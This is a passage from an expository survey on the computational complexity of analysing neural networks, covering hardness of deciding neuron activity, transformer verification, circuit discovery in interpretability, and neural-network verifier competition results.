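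Positivity is the problem of deciding whether a network's output is greater than zero on at least one real input vector. The output neuron has no ReLU, so its output is its pre-activation, and positivity is the question of whether that neuron is ever active. For networks with one hidden layer (two layers, counting the output layer), positivity is W[1]-hard with respect to the input dimension d.

The proof uses a version of Clique in which every node has one of k colours and the clique must contain exactly one node of each colour. The network has one input per colour, whose value selects a node. The construction assigns each node a whole number so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 and 21 have this property.

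The hidden layer computes two sets of spikes. A spike is a function that rises from 0 to 1 at a chosen value, falls back to 0, and stays at 0 everywhere else, and three ReLUs are enough to build one. The spikes are as follows:

- For every node, there is a spike where the input for its colour equals its number. The spike reaches zero at a distance of 1/8.
- For every edge, there is a spike where the inputs for its two colours add up to the sum of its endpoints' numbers. The spike reaches zero at a distance of 1/4.

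The edge spikes depend on sums because a hidden neuron directly above the inputs can only test one weighted sum. It cannot separately test whether one input equals 1 and another equals 8. No two pairs have the same sum, so a sum of 9 identifies the pair 1 and 8.

For k colours, the output neuron adds up all the spikes and subtracts k + k(k−1)/2 − 1. At most one node spike per colour and one edge spike per pair of colours can be positive at once, and each is at most 1. The neuron is therefore active only if all of these are positive, which happens only when the input is near the numbers assigned to k nodes that form a clique.

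For example, suppose the red nodes are numbered 1 and 2, the green nodes 4 and 8, and the blue nodes 13 and 21. The edges are 1–8, 1–13, 8–13, 2–4 and 2–21. With three colours, the neuron subtracts 5.

| Input (red, green, blue) | Node spikes | Edge spikes | Pre-activation | Active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 8, 13) | 3 | 3 | 1 | yes |
| (1.05, 8, 13) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.2 | yes |
| (2, 4, 21) | 3 | 2 | 0 | no |
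| (1.5, 8, 13) | 2 | 1 | −2 | no |

The third input selects one node of each colour, but nodes 4 and 21 are not connected, so one edge spike is missing. The fourth input has a red value between two nodes.

This network has 33 hidden neurons but only three inputs. In general, the number of inputs equals the number of colours, however large the graph is. An algorithm that decided positivity in time f(d) times a fixed polynomial would therefore find coloured cliques in time f(k) times a fixed polynomial. Every problem in W[1] would then be fixed-parameter tractable. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm decides positivity for one hidden layer in time f(d) · N^o(d), where N is the number of bits in the instance.

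Assuming sparse and small weights doesn't help, because each hidden neuron here already has at most two nonzero weights and all the numbers stay polynomially small. Restricting the inputs to a sufficiently large box doesn't help either. Approximating the maximum pre-activation on such a box to within any factor is just as hard, because it would reveal whether the maximum is positive. Froese and colleagues also show how to remove all the biases by adding one input.

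### A geometric version of the same problem

A neuron above one hidden layer without biases is never active exactly when the zonotope of its positively weighted hidden neurons lies inside the zonotope of its negatively weighted ones. A zonotope is the set of all points one can reach by adding up given vectors, each multiplied by some number between 0 and 1. Here the vectors are the hidden neurons' weight vectors, after rescaling the hidden neurons so that each has weight 1 or −1 in the neuron's input sum.

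A neuron with pre-activation ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) is never active, because its first zonotope, the line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1), lies inside its second, the unit square. Reversing all three signs swaps the zonotopes, and the neuron is then active at some inputs, such as (1, −1).

Researchers in robotics and control also need to test whether one zonotope contains another. The clique construction shows that this is hard even in low dimensions, because non-containment is W[1]-hard when parameterized by the dimension.

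### What extra layers add

With ℓ layers, positivity is W[ℓ−1]-hard when parameterized by the number of inputs, so each extra hidden layer raises this lower bound by one level of the W-hierarchy. Dominating Set, a standard W[2]-hard problem, shows how a second hidden layer helps encode harder problems. The task is to decide whether a graph has k nodes such that every other node is connected to at least one of them.

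Again the network has k inputs, each selecting a node by its number. The first hidden layer computes a spike for each possible choice. For each node of the graph, the second hidden layer adds up the spikes for that node and its neighbours and caps the total at 1. The output neuron adds up these capped values and subtracts one less than the number of nodes. It is active only if every capped value is positive, which means every node is selected or connected to a selected one.

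The capped values act as "or", and the final sum acts as "and". Each further hidden layer adds another alternation between the two. (For an even number of hidden layers, this is essentially the whole proof. For an odd number, the formulas contain negated variables, and Froese and colleagues need extra neurons to ensure that the inputs select k different variables.)

If the depth has no limit, the problem is NP-hard even with a single real-valued input. The proof stores the k selections as the digits of one number. With variables numbered 0 to 9, for example, 472 stands for variables 4, 7 and 2. The first hidden layer has a pair of ReLUs for each of 100, 200, ..., 900, and each pair's combined output is 1 if the input has reached that value. For 472, these outputs add up to 4, the first digit. The next layer does the same with the remainder, 72, and the values 10, 20, ..., 90. Once the digits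 are separate, the remaining layers evaluate the formula as before. Inputs other than whole numbers may produce meaningless digits, but this is harmless because the last part of the network is never active on any real input if the formula has no solution.

Unless P = NP, no algorithm decides positivity in polynomial time for one-input networks of arbitrary depth. With one hidden layer, the same question is trivial, because n neurons divide a line into at most n + 1 intervals.

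### How close to optimal is enumeration?

Froese and colleagues describe the n^((ℓ−1)d) enumeration as essentially optimal under the Exponential Time Hypothesis. For any fixed number of layers, the exponent has to grow at least in proportion to d, and for a single input, at least in proportion to ℓ. By splitting the digits among several inputs, they also show that the exponent cannot always grow more slowly than (ℓ + d)². This rules out a running time of N^(ℓ+d), which the first two bounds would allow and which would be much faster than N^((ℓ−1)d) for a network with many inputs and many layers.

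None of these bounds rules out reducing the exponent by a constant factor, and Froese and colleagues leave open whether a running time of about n^(cd) is possible for some c below 1. Such a reduction could matter a great deal in practice. For one hidden layer of n = 1,000 neurons and d = 10 inputs, halving the exponent would reduce n^d from 10^30 to 10^15.

The exact level of positivity in the W-hierarchy is also unknown. With one hidden layer, the problem belongs to W[P], which contains every numbered level of the hierarchy, but nobody has shown that it belongs to any of those levels or that it is W[2]-hard.

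### Transformers without a length limit

A transformer computes a vector for every token in a sequence and uses attention to pass information between positions. At each position, an attention head computes a score for each position it can attend to and takes a weighted average of the vectors there. Language models use softmax weights, which give every such position some weight in exact arithmetic. Theorists often study hard attention instead, where all the weight goes to the highest score. When positions tie, average-hard attention averages them, while unique hard attention picks the leftmost or the rightmost.

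Sälzer and colleagues used tiling problems to prove their undecidability result for idealised encoders with average-hard attention. In a tiling problem, we are given a set of tiles and rules about which may be neighbours, and must decide whether a valid arrangement leads from a given first tile to a given last one. Successive rows of tiles can record a computer's memory at successive moments, so no algorithm solves this problem for arrangements of unlimited size.

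The encoder receives the arrangement as a sequence of tokens, with one tile from the first row, two from the second, three from the third, and so on. Two layers calculate each tile's row and column from the position encodings. Attention heads in the next layer fetch the neighbouring tiles. For a tile in row r, the next tile in the same row is one position later, and the tile in the same column of the next row is r positions later. A final layer collects any violations, so the encoder accepts exactly the valid arrangements.

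For a sequence of length n, these calculations need only a number of bits proportional to log n, so the problem remains undecidable for transformers with logarithmic precision. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) shows that, on individual inputs, such transformers compute only functions in TC0, a class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. Under standard assumptions, they therefore cannot solve every system of linear equations, even though questions about all of their inputs are still undecidable.

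### What fixed precision restores

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* adds that practical transformers use a fixed number of bits for each value, regardless of input length. Under that restriction, and with periodic position encodings, Sälzer and colleagues prove that any very long accepted sequence contains a stretch that can be removed without changing the output, because attention computed with so few bits gives the same result without it. So if a transformer accepts any sequence, it accepts one of at most exponential length. This puts the problem in NEXPTIME for both softmax and hard attention.

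In these encoders, every position can attend to every other. Models that generate text use a mask, which lets each position attend only to positions up to its own. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study unique hard attention with masks and no other information about position. Their transformer accepts a sequence if a fixed weighted sum of the values at the last position is greater than zero, which is the same condition as a learned direction being active at that position.

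For these transformers, deciding whether any sequence is accepted is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with exponential memory. The proof again uses tiles, but now each tile comes after its column number, written in N bits. One attention head fetches the most recent separator between tiles, to check that the column number has increased by one. Another fetches the most recent tile with the same column number, which is the neighbouring tile in the previous row. With N bits, rows can have 2^N tiles, although the transformer's size grows only polynomially in N.

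The number of rows can be larger still. Bergsträßer and colleagues use the rows to record the steps of a counter with 2^n bits, which makes the shortest accepted sequence at least 2^(2^n) tokens long. For n = 10, that is more than 10^308 tokens. The result also holds when every value has a fixed number of bits.

The problem's hardness depends on which of the tied positions the head selects. If the mask limits attention to earlier positions and ties go to the leftmost, the head retrieves the first match instead of the most recent one. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that the problem is then in NEXPTIME.

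Recurrent networks, which process tokens one at a time and update a fixed-size state, are easier to analyse. If the state holds D values of k bits each, the network has at most 2^(kD) states. A shortest token sequence that activates the component never visits the same state twice, so its length is at most this number. A search has to store only the current state and the number of steps taken, so polynomial memory is enough.

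The table summarises the results for transformers. "Any activating sequence?" is the question of whether some sequence makes the output meet a fixed condition.

| Transformer | Length | Precision | Any activating sequence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-hard attention, rich position encodings (Sälzer and colleagues) | unlimited | unlimited or logarithmic | undecidable |
| The same | at most n, written as n marks | unlimited | NP-complete |
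| The same | at most n, written in binary | unlimited | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Softmax or average-hard attention, periodic positions (Sälzer and colleagues) | unlimited | fixed | in NEXPTIME |
| The same, but arbitrary position encodings | unlimited | fixed | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Unique hard attention with masks (Bergsträßer and colleagues) | unlimited | fixed or unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete |
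| The same, with attention only to earlier positions and leftmost ties | unlimited | fixed or unlimited | in NEXPTIME |

The hardness results for NEXPTIME and EXPSPACE hold even if P equals NP. Some problems in these classes provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so the complete problems have none either.

### Does softmax make a difference?

The hardness and undecidability results in the table rely on hard attention, and Sälzer and colleagues left open whether softmax attention also leads to undecidability. Bergsträßer and colleagues report that Sälzer and others answered this in 2026, showing that verification is undecidable for softmax and average-hard transformers without position encodings if the precision is finite but has no upper limit.

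Fixed precision appears to make it easier to determine whether any input activates a component. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) considers fixed-precision softmax transformers without position encodings, in which each position attends only to strictly earlier ones. It shows that each has an equivalent formula in a restricted two-variable logic that can compare positions only by their order. Algorithms exist for deciding whether any finite sequence satisfies such a formula, so the question is decidable for these transformers.

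The difficulty of these questions depends partly on how long the formula has to be. The EXPSPACE-hardness result for unique hard attention does not automatically carry over to fixed-precision softmax attention, because unique hard attention can express everything that fixed-precision softmax attention can, but the reverse may not hold. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how compactly softmax transformers can encode sequences with large counters.

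### What a length limit costs

If the length of the input is limited, it is possible in principle to try every sequence, but this is feasible only for very short ones. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a million forward passes per second, trying every sequence of two tokens takes about 42 minutes. Trying every sequence of three tokens takes about four years, and every sequence of four takes nearly 200,000 years.

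The exponent in this search is the length L, and the clique problem suggests that this is unavoidable. Suppose the tokens are the nodes of a graph, and an attention head at each position attends to an earlier token that is the same as its own token or not connected to it, if there is one. A small ReLU network at each position can then detect whether the head found such a token, and a second attention layer can pass any detection to the last position. The component at the last position is active only if nothing was detected, so a sequence of L tokens activates it exactly when the tokens form a clique of L nodes.

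Masked transformers with unique hard attention can carry out this construction, and their size depends on the graph but not on the sequence length L. So the problem is W[1]-hard for them when parameterized by L. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm solves it in time f(L) · N^o(L), where N is the size of the transformer.

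## How hard are the same questions about circuits?

Finding a small group of neurons that reproduces a network's output by itself is NP-complete for a single input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for all inputs. Deciding whether a neuron is ever active is trivial when the network has only one input bit, but finding such a group is still hard, because the hard part is choosing the neurons. Some weaker versions of the problem have fast algorithms.

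### Circuits that work alone

A circuit is a subset of a network's neurons, together with the connections among them. Interpretability researchers look for circuits because they suspect that small subnetworks carry out particular tasks inside large models. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses how hard this search is for plain ReLU networks. The networks take bit strings as input, and their output is 1 if the output neuron is active and 0 otherwise.

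A circuit is sufficient if setting every neuron outside it to zero leaves the network's output unchanged. It must include the output neuron and the input neurons, one per input bit. The whole network is always sufficient, so the search needs a limit on the circuit's size.

Sufficiency also depends on which inputs are considered. A circuit is locally sufficient if it matches the network on one given input or a finite list of inputs, and globally sufficient if it matches on every possible input.

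### Choosing a circuit for one input

For one input, the circuit itself is a short certificate, because a single forward pass is enough to check whether it gives the right output, so the problem is in NP. Adolfi and colleagues show that it is NP-hard by a reduction from Clique, the problem of finding k mutually connected nodes in a graph.

For a graph with nodes A, B, C and D and edges AB, AC, BC and CD, and with k equal to 3, the corresponding network has ten neurons: one input neuron, one neuron for each node, one for each edge and one output neuron. Each node neuron copies the input. Each edge neuron adds up the outputs of its two node neurons and subtracts 1, so it outputs 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. The output neuron adds up the edge neurons and subtracts 2. On the input 1, all four edge neurons output 1, so the output neuron has a pre-activation of 2 and is active.

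We can now ask whether the network has a sufficient circuit of at most eight neurons. The output neuron stays active only if at least three edge neurons are on, and each of these needs both of its node neurons. The input neuron, the output neuron and three edge neurons make five, which leaves room for only three node neurons. Three nodes have three edges among them only if they are all connected to each other. Nodes A, B and C are, so their node neurons, the neurons for the three edges between them, and the input and output neurons form a sufficient circuit of exactly eight neurons.

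For general k, the output neuron subtracts k(k−1)/2 − 1 and the size limit is k + k(k−1)/2 + 2. If the graph has fewer than k(k−1)/2 edges, it cannot contain a clique of size k, so no network is needed. A fast method for finding small sufficient circuits would therefore also find cliques quickly.

The network in this proof has only two hidden layers, one input bit, one output, and weights of 0 and 1, however large the graph is. The biases and the size of the circuit depend only on k. The problem is therefore W[1]-hard even if all these quantities are small at once, so keeping models shallow doesn't remove the difficulty. Since there are only two possible inputs, two forward passes are enough to find out when every neuron is active. But a network with n neurons has up to 2^n circuits, and trying them all is feasible only if both its depth and its width are small.

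The example also shows that a minimal circuit, one from which nothing can be removed, may not be the smallest. If we remove only the edge neuron AB, the edge neurons AC, BC and CD keep the output active. All nine remaining neurons are needed, because three edge neurons must be on and the three that remain involve all four nodes. The smallest sufficient circuit has eight neurons.

### The extra quantifier for all inputs

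With many input bits, even checking whether a proposed circuit is sufficient on every input is hard. Suppose an output neuron has no bias and its only input is a neuron v, with weight 1. The output neuron is active exactly when v is, and it is never active if we remove v. The circuit without v is therefore globally sufficient exactly when v is never active, and certifying that v is never active is coNP-complete.

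Finding a small globally sufficient circuit requires choosing a small circuit that gives the network's output on every input. This choice, followed by a check over all inputs, puts the problem in Σ2p, and Adolfi and colleagues prove that it is as hard as any problem in that class. They reduce from the problem of deciding whether a few terms of an always-true formula are enough to keep it always true.

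For example, the formula

"x1 and x2" or "x1 and not x2" or "not x1" or "x2"

is always true. The network for it has two input neurons and four literal neurons, for x1, not x1, x2 and not x2. It has two neurons for each of the four terms, and its output neuron is active if any term is true. One further neuron, a gadget, switches off all the terms if the circuit lacks any literal neuron that should be on for the current input. This makes 16 neurons, and the output is 1 on every input.

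On the input (1, 1), eight neurons are enough: the two inputs, the literal neurons for x1 and x2, the gadget, the two neurons for the term "x2", and the output neuron. This circuit gives the wrong output on each of the other three inputs. A globally sufficient circuit needs all the literal neurons and enough terms to cover every assignment. The smallest choice is the three terms "x1 and not x2", "not x1", and "x2", which brings the circuit to 14 neurons.

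Adolfi and colleagues argue that the gap between the two problems partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the model on one data set but not on other inputs. The theorems give a reason to expect such failures, but we can't use them to estimate how common the failures are.

The one-input problem is NP-complete, so one can translate it in polynomial time into a logical formula and give that formula to a satisfiability solver. These solvers work well on many practical problems, even though satisfiability is hard in the worst case. No such polynomial-time translation exists for the all-inputs problem unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to NP.

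### Why neurons are harder to leave out than inputs

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies the related problem of which inputs to a system can be left out while the rest still determine its decision in every allowed case. When a compact logic circuit describes the system, deciding whether even one particular input can be left out is coNP-complete. Two allowed cases that differ only in that input but require different decisions are enough to show that it can't be.

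If all combinations of input values are allowed, there is exactly one smallest set of inputs that determines the decision, and it consists of every input that can ever change the decision. Because this set is unique, deciding whether k inputs are enough is only coNP-complete. When some combinations cannot occur, different sets of inputs may each determine the decision, and the problem becomes Σ2p-complete.

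The minimal circuits with eight and nine neurons show that neurons offer this choice even when every input is allowed. Both circuits also match the network on the input 0, where every output is 0. Simas treats selecting inputs and selecting neurons as separate tasks, so neither result proves the other. But comparing them shows that the questions about circuits are harder because a neuron may be needed in one circuit and useless in another.

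An experiment with a digit classifier shows how much the domain can matter. The classifier is a decision tree that reads an image as 16 blocks, each with one of four values. Simas finds that 11 blocks are enough to recover every prediction on 510 held-out inputs, but that 15 are necessary over all 4^16 (about 4.3 billion) combinations of values. Computing the exact answer was feasible because each leaf of a decision tree covers a simple box of inputs, so one can compare the boxes instead of checking every input.

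### Counting and approximating

If a network has many sufficient circuits, even a crude search may find one, but each is then a competing explanation of the same behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues therefore ask how hard it is to count them. In the Clique network, every clique of k nodes corresponds to exactly one sufficient circuit within the size limit, so counting the circuits also counts the cliques. Counting the circuits that are sufficient for one input is #P-complete. Counting those that are sufficient for all inputs is #P-hard, but it may not belong to #P, because checking a single circuit is no longer quick.

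A circuit slightly larger than the smallest would still be useful. However, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time method always gets within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest size. Nor can one choose any percentage, such as 1%, and always get within that percentage of the smallest size in polynomial time. (The proof of this requires every neuron in a circuit to be connected to the input through the circuit.) Adolfi and colleagues also rule out three weaker kinds of method:

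- one that always runs quickly and is wrong on only a small number of instances;
- one that uses randomness, always runs quickly and is right with high probability on every instance;
- one that is always right and runs quickly with high probability.

These results leave room for a method that guarantees a circuit at most, say, twice as large as necessary.

Researchers also look for circuits by intervening on the whole network. In ablation, they set some neurons to zero and see whether the output changes. Zero is a somewhat arbitrary value, since a neuron may rarely output it in normal operation. In patching, they instead set neurons to the values those neurons have on a different input. The table shows how hard these searches are, where u is the limit on the number of neurons.

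| Question | Given inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons? | NP-complete | Σ2p-complete |
| Can removing at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can patching at most u neurons produce a chosen input's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do at most u neurons exist that overlap every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
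| Does the output survive the removal of any u neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |

The last question can feasibly be answered when the given set is small, because one can try all its subsets. For a set of 20 neurons and one input, this takes about a million forward passes. Covering all inputs this way also requires the number of input bits to be small.

### Neurons that separate two lists

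Given a list X of inputs that contain some concept and a list Y of inputs that don't, a fast algorithm can find the neurons that respond to everything in X and nothing in Y. Finding such neurons is one of the oldest problems in interpretability. Adolfi and colleagues call them gnostic neurons, after a term from neuroscience, and require their activations to be at least a chosen threshold on X and below it on Y.

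To find them, one runs the network once on each input, records every neuron's activation and keeps the neurons that meet both conditions. With 5,000 inputs in each list, this takes 10,000 forward passes, however many neurons there are. The problem remains easy if one also requires that changing the neuron affects the network's output on these inputs.

The test covers only the listed inputs. Adolfi and colleagues leave open the complexity of the all-inputs version, and the answer depends on how the question is phrased. If Y must contain every input outside X, checking a single neuron is coNP-hard, because when X is empty, the question becomes whether the neuron is never active.

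### Quasi-minimal circuits

Finding a circuit also becomes easy if it only has to be quasi-minimal, a much weaker requirement than being the smallest. A quasi-minimal circuit is a sufficient circuit with at least one known breaking point, a neuron whose removal changes the output. The other neurons may or may not be necessary.

For one input, Adolfi and colleagues find such a circuit by binary search. The method assumes that removing every neuron changes the output. It works as follows:

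1. Put the neurons in any order. Removing none of them preserves the output, and removing all of them does not.
2. Remove the first half of the list and run the network.
3. If the output is still right, try removing more neurons. If it is wrong, try removing fewer. Each time, go halfway between the largest number known to work and the smallest number known to fail.
4. Stop when these two numbers differ by one. The neurons that remain after the last successful removal form the circuit, and the next neuron in the order is a breaking point.

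The search takes only about 20 forward passes for a network with a million neurons. It only needs one number of removed neurons that works and one that fails, since success must turn into failure somewhere between them. It doesn't assume that removing more neurons always makes things worse.

The circuit that the search returns depends on the order in which it removes neurons. In the ten-neuron network for the graph, suppose the order begins with the node neuron D, then the edge neurons CD and AB. Removing D and CD preserves the output, but also removing AB changes it, so the search returns the smallest circuit, which has eight neurons. If the order instead begins with the node neurons D and A, the search removes D and stops, because also removing A would change the output. The resulting circuit has nine neurons, including the edge neuron CD, which can no longer turn on.

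### Why greedy discovery partly succeeds

Many automated methods for finding circuits are greedy. An influential one, which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, goes through a network's components one at a time and removes each one if doing so changes the network's behaviour only slightly. It runs in polynomial time, so it can't be expected to solve the NP-hard problems above. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that it often gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits.

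This account also fits the known weaknesses of such methods, whose circuits may fail on inputs outside the test set, contain unnecessary parts, and vary with the task and settings. But quasi-minimality explains only a little of the methods' success, because it is so weak that a whole network with even one indispensable neuron already has it. Whether a greedy method finds a small circuit therefore depends on the network and the order in which it removes parts.

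Repeating the greedy procedure gives a stronger guarantee. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes an exhaustive version that repeatedly goes through the remaining components until it can't remove any single one. The result is a locally minimal circuit, in which every component is a breaking point. For n components, this needs at most about n²/2 tests, compared with n for a single pass and about log n for binary search. When the aim is sufficiency on one input, each test is one forward pass, so the method still takes polynomial time.

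Even a locally minimal circuit can be much larger than necessary. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network that computes

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x

for x between 0 and 1, with a separate hidden neuron for each of the three parts. Removing any one of them changes the output, so every greedy method stops immediately. Yet the first two neurons cancel, and removing both leaves the output unchanged. To avoid such cases, one needs a circuit from which no group of neurons can be removed. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether one can always find such a circuit quickly, even for one input, when its size doesn't matter.

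### Circuits with certificates

Small continuous regions are a middle case between a finite list of inputs and all possible inputs. Hadad and colleagues use a neural network verifier to certify circuits on such regions, which contain every input within a small distance of any image in a sample set. They prove that the circuit's output scores stay within a fixed tolerance of the full network's scores throughout these regions, a guarantee called input robustness.

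To turn this into an ordinary verification problem, they combine a copy of the circuit with the full network to form one larger network that feeds the same input to both. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, must then prove that no input in the region makes the two sets of scores differ by more than the tolerance. A greedy search removes a component only if this proof succeeds.

Hadad and colleagues tested the method on image networks of the kind used in verification competitions, finding one circuit for each of 100 batches of images. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the components were single neurons. For object recognition (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and images from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet), they were convolutional filters, each a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of the image. The table compares the certified circuits with those the same greedy search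 found when it checked only sampled inputs. "Robust" is the share of these sampling-based circuits that met the tolerance throughout the region.

| Task | Sampled: size | Sampled: robust | Certified: size | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

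The certified circuits are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, and all of them are robust by construction. Most of the sampled circuits failed on some input close to those used to find them. However, the sampling method took under half a second per circuit on average, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would have done with more samples or a deliberate search for failures.

A second guarantee, patching robustness, concerns the values given to the neurons outside the circuit. The circuit has to stay within the tolerance on the sample images for every combination of values those neurons take when the full network runs on an input in the region. Of the circuits found by fixing those neurons at zero, between 38% and 58% passed this test, depending on the task. With average values instead of zeros, between 33% and 63% passed. Finding certified circuits of similar size took from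 about three minutes on TaxiNet to an hour and a half on CIFAR-10.

Under certain conditions, combining the two guarantees also rules out cancelling pairs like the one above. Hadad and colleagues show that adding components to a certified circuit then never breaks the guarantee. So if a group of components could be removed, each member could also be removed on its own, and a single greedy pass would have found one. The pass therefore leaves a circuit from which no group can be removed.

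One of these conditions requires the range of patched values to include every mixture of values that different inputs produce. The values that actually occur in a network may not satisfy this. In the small network from earlier, h1 and h2 can each be 0.7, but never both on the same input. One could allow all such mixtures, but the circuit would then have to withstand combinations that never occur.

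Under the same conditions, Hadad and colleagues can sometimes prove that a circuit is the smallest possible. They look for blocking sets, groups of components whose removal always breaks the guarantee. Every valid circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set, so the size of the smallest collection that does this is a lower limit on the circuit's size. Finding that collection is an NP-complete problem, but existing solvers often handle it well. Using only blocking sets of up to three components, they obtained limits that some of their greedy circuits matched exactly.

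These certificates cover only the neighbourhoods of the chosen images, and each requires many calls to a verifier. According to Hadad and colleagues, verifiers now routinely handle moderately large image networks, but transformers remain a major challenge.

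## Do worst-case results say anything about trained networks?

The hardness theorems don't show that any trained network is hard to analyse, and no known theorem shows that trained networks are easy to analyse. In practice, verifiers answer most questions about small networks and small sets of inputs within minutes. They have answered questions about every possible input to a trained network mainly when the network has a handful of input variables.

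There is a serious argument that the hardness theorems don't matter for trained networks. The reductions construct networks whose weights encode a puzzle, such as a 3SAT formula. Training instead starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to reduce the error on a data set. It doesn't aim to encode a puzzle, and perhaps no trained network ever does. If so, a fast method could be right about every trained network and fail only on constructed ones, and P ≠ NP would have no practical consequences for interpretability.

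### Hard problems with easy instances

Satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem, supports this objection. Modern solvers settle many formulas from chip design and software checking that have millions of variables, yet they can fail on random 3SAT formulas with several hundred variables and about 4.27 clauses per variable. Industrial formulas have structure that solvers exploit, although nobody has fully explained what it is.

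A formula can also be hard for a solver but obvious to a person. The claim that 21 pigeons fit into 20 holes with no two sharing a hole can be written as a formula with 420 variables, one for each pair of a pigeon and a hole. The formula is unsatisfiable because there are more pigeons than holes. But Haken proved in 1985 that resolution, the kind of reasoning behind most solvers, needs exponentially long proofs for formulas of this type. Rewritten with three literals per clause, the formula gives a neuron that is never active, for the same simple reason.

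Worst-case hardness implies little about average-case hardness, the difficulty of instances drawn from a probability distribution. Nobody has shown that P ≠ NP would make even one NP problem hard on typical instances. For some counting problems, though, typical instances are about as hard as the worst ones. Lipton showed in 1991 that this holds for the permanent, a #P-hard quantity computed from a square matrix, when the arithmetic is done modulo a large prime. A comparable theorem for trained networks would need a mathematical description of the networks that training tends to produce, and no usable description exists for realistic cases.

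### What verifiers manage

The best systematic evidence comes from an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 verifiers did on 3,373 questions in the main track. Each question specifies a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. The verifier has to find an input in the set whose output meets the condition or prove that there is none. Asking whether a component is ever active on a set is a special case.

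The winner was α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Hadad and colleagues used to certify circuits. It solved 3,164 questions, or 93.8%. Excluding questions about very small sentence classifiers, which make up almost a third of the total, it solved 90.9%. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks. Approximate time limits are averages per question.

| Networks | Parameters | Input variables | Inputs covered | Time limit | Solved |
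|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded 3SAT formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | whole box | about 100 s | 100% |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | all states | about 90 s | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | ranges of situations | 116 s | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | box around rephrasings | 20 s | 100% |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | near one image | 100 s | 80% |
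| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | near one image | 100 s | 61.5% |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | near one image | about 20 min | 100% |

When Katz and colleagues first checked these properties on the aircraft networks, the running times ranged from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. Three verifiers now settle all 186 questions within the time limit, many in a few seconds.

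The 3SAT row is the most direct test of what the theorems mean in practice, because those networks come from a reduction much like the one described earlier. Each encodes a random formula. With 100 variables and 500 clauses, such a network has 700 hidden neurons and about 5 × 10^210 conceivable activation patterns. Four verifiers solved all 100 questions. So even the networks built to prove hardness aren't hard at this size, at least when the formulas are random. (A good satisfiability solver typically needs well under a second for a random formula with 100 variables.)

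These percentages don't measure how hard a typical trained network is. Participants vote on which benchmarks go into the main track, and some proposers remove easy questions beforehand. For the CIFAR-100 networks, the proposers removed every image that a simple bounding method could already handle.

One set of results avoids this selection. Before the competition, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six image classifiers to check whether any small change to the image would lead to a wrong label. Each run had a limit of 1,000 seconds, and 2,994 of the 60,000 runs (4.99%) timed out. This rate understates the difficulty because the networks misclassify about 39% of the images, and a misclassified image is already a counterexample. Among runs on correctly classified images, about 8% timed out.

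Kaulen also trained these networks with a method designed to make them easier to verify, so ordinary networks may be harder to verify. Making a network wider raised the timeout rate from 6.58% to 14.33% in one setting and left it almost unchanged in another. For the competition, he chose 60 of the questions, many of them slow or unsolved, and α,β-CROWN answered 38.

Difficulty depends on how a network is written down as well as on the function it computes. The tool Relusplitter rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but fewer of its neurons are provably always on or always off. On a benchmark that includes such rewritten networks, the top two verifiers solved all 120 questions, while another, NNV, solved 47.5%.

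### Finding an active input and ruling one out

In these tests, it is usually much easier to find an input that meets a condition than to prove that none exists. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, follows the network's gradients to look for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property with quickly computed bounds. On the sentence classifiers, it found a counterexample for all 662 properties that had one, but proved only 161 of the 418 that hold. On the 3SAT networks, two other verifiers found a solution to all 50 satisfiable formulas, but couldn't prove for any of the 50 unsatisfiable ones that no solution exists.

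For components, this suggests that a gradient search will often find an activating input if one exists. Showing that a component is never active on part of the domain takes much more work.

But a gradient search can fail badly when someone designs the network and question to defeat it. The competition includes a benchmark with planted counterexamples that are hard to find this way. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of the benchmark's 60 questions, and SuperSimple found none.

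Claims to have proved that no counterexample exists also deserve some caution, because the organisers accept them unless another verifier produces a valid counterexample. They don't yet require a proof that other software can check. On the vision transformer benchmark, a verifier called ACT claimed to have proved all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The proposers had removed most properties with counterexamples from that benchmark, so it would rarely expose a false proof. On other benchmarks, the organisers marked ten of ACT's results as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample.

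### The distance to language models

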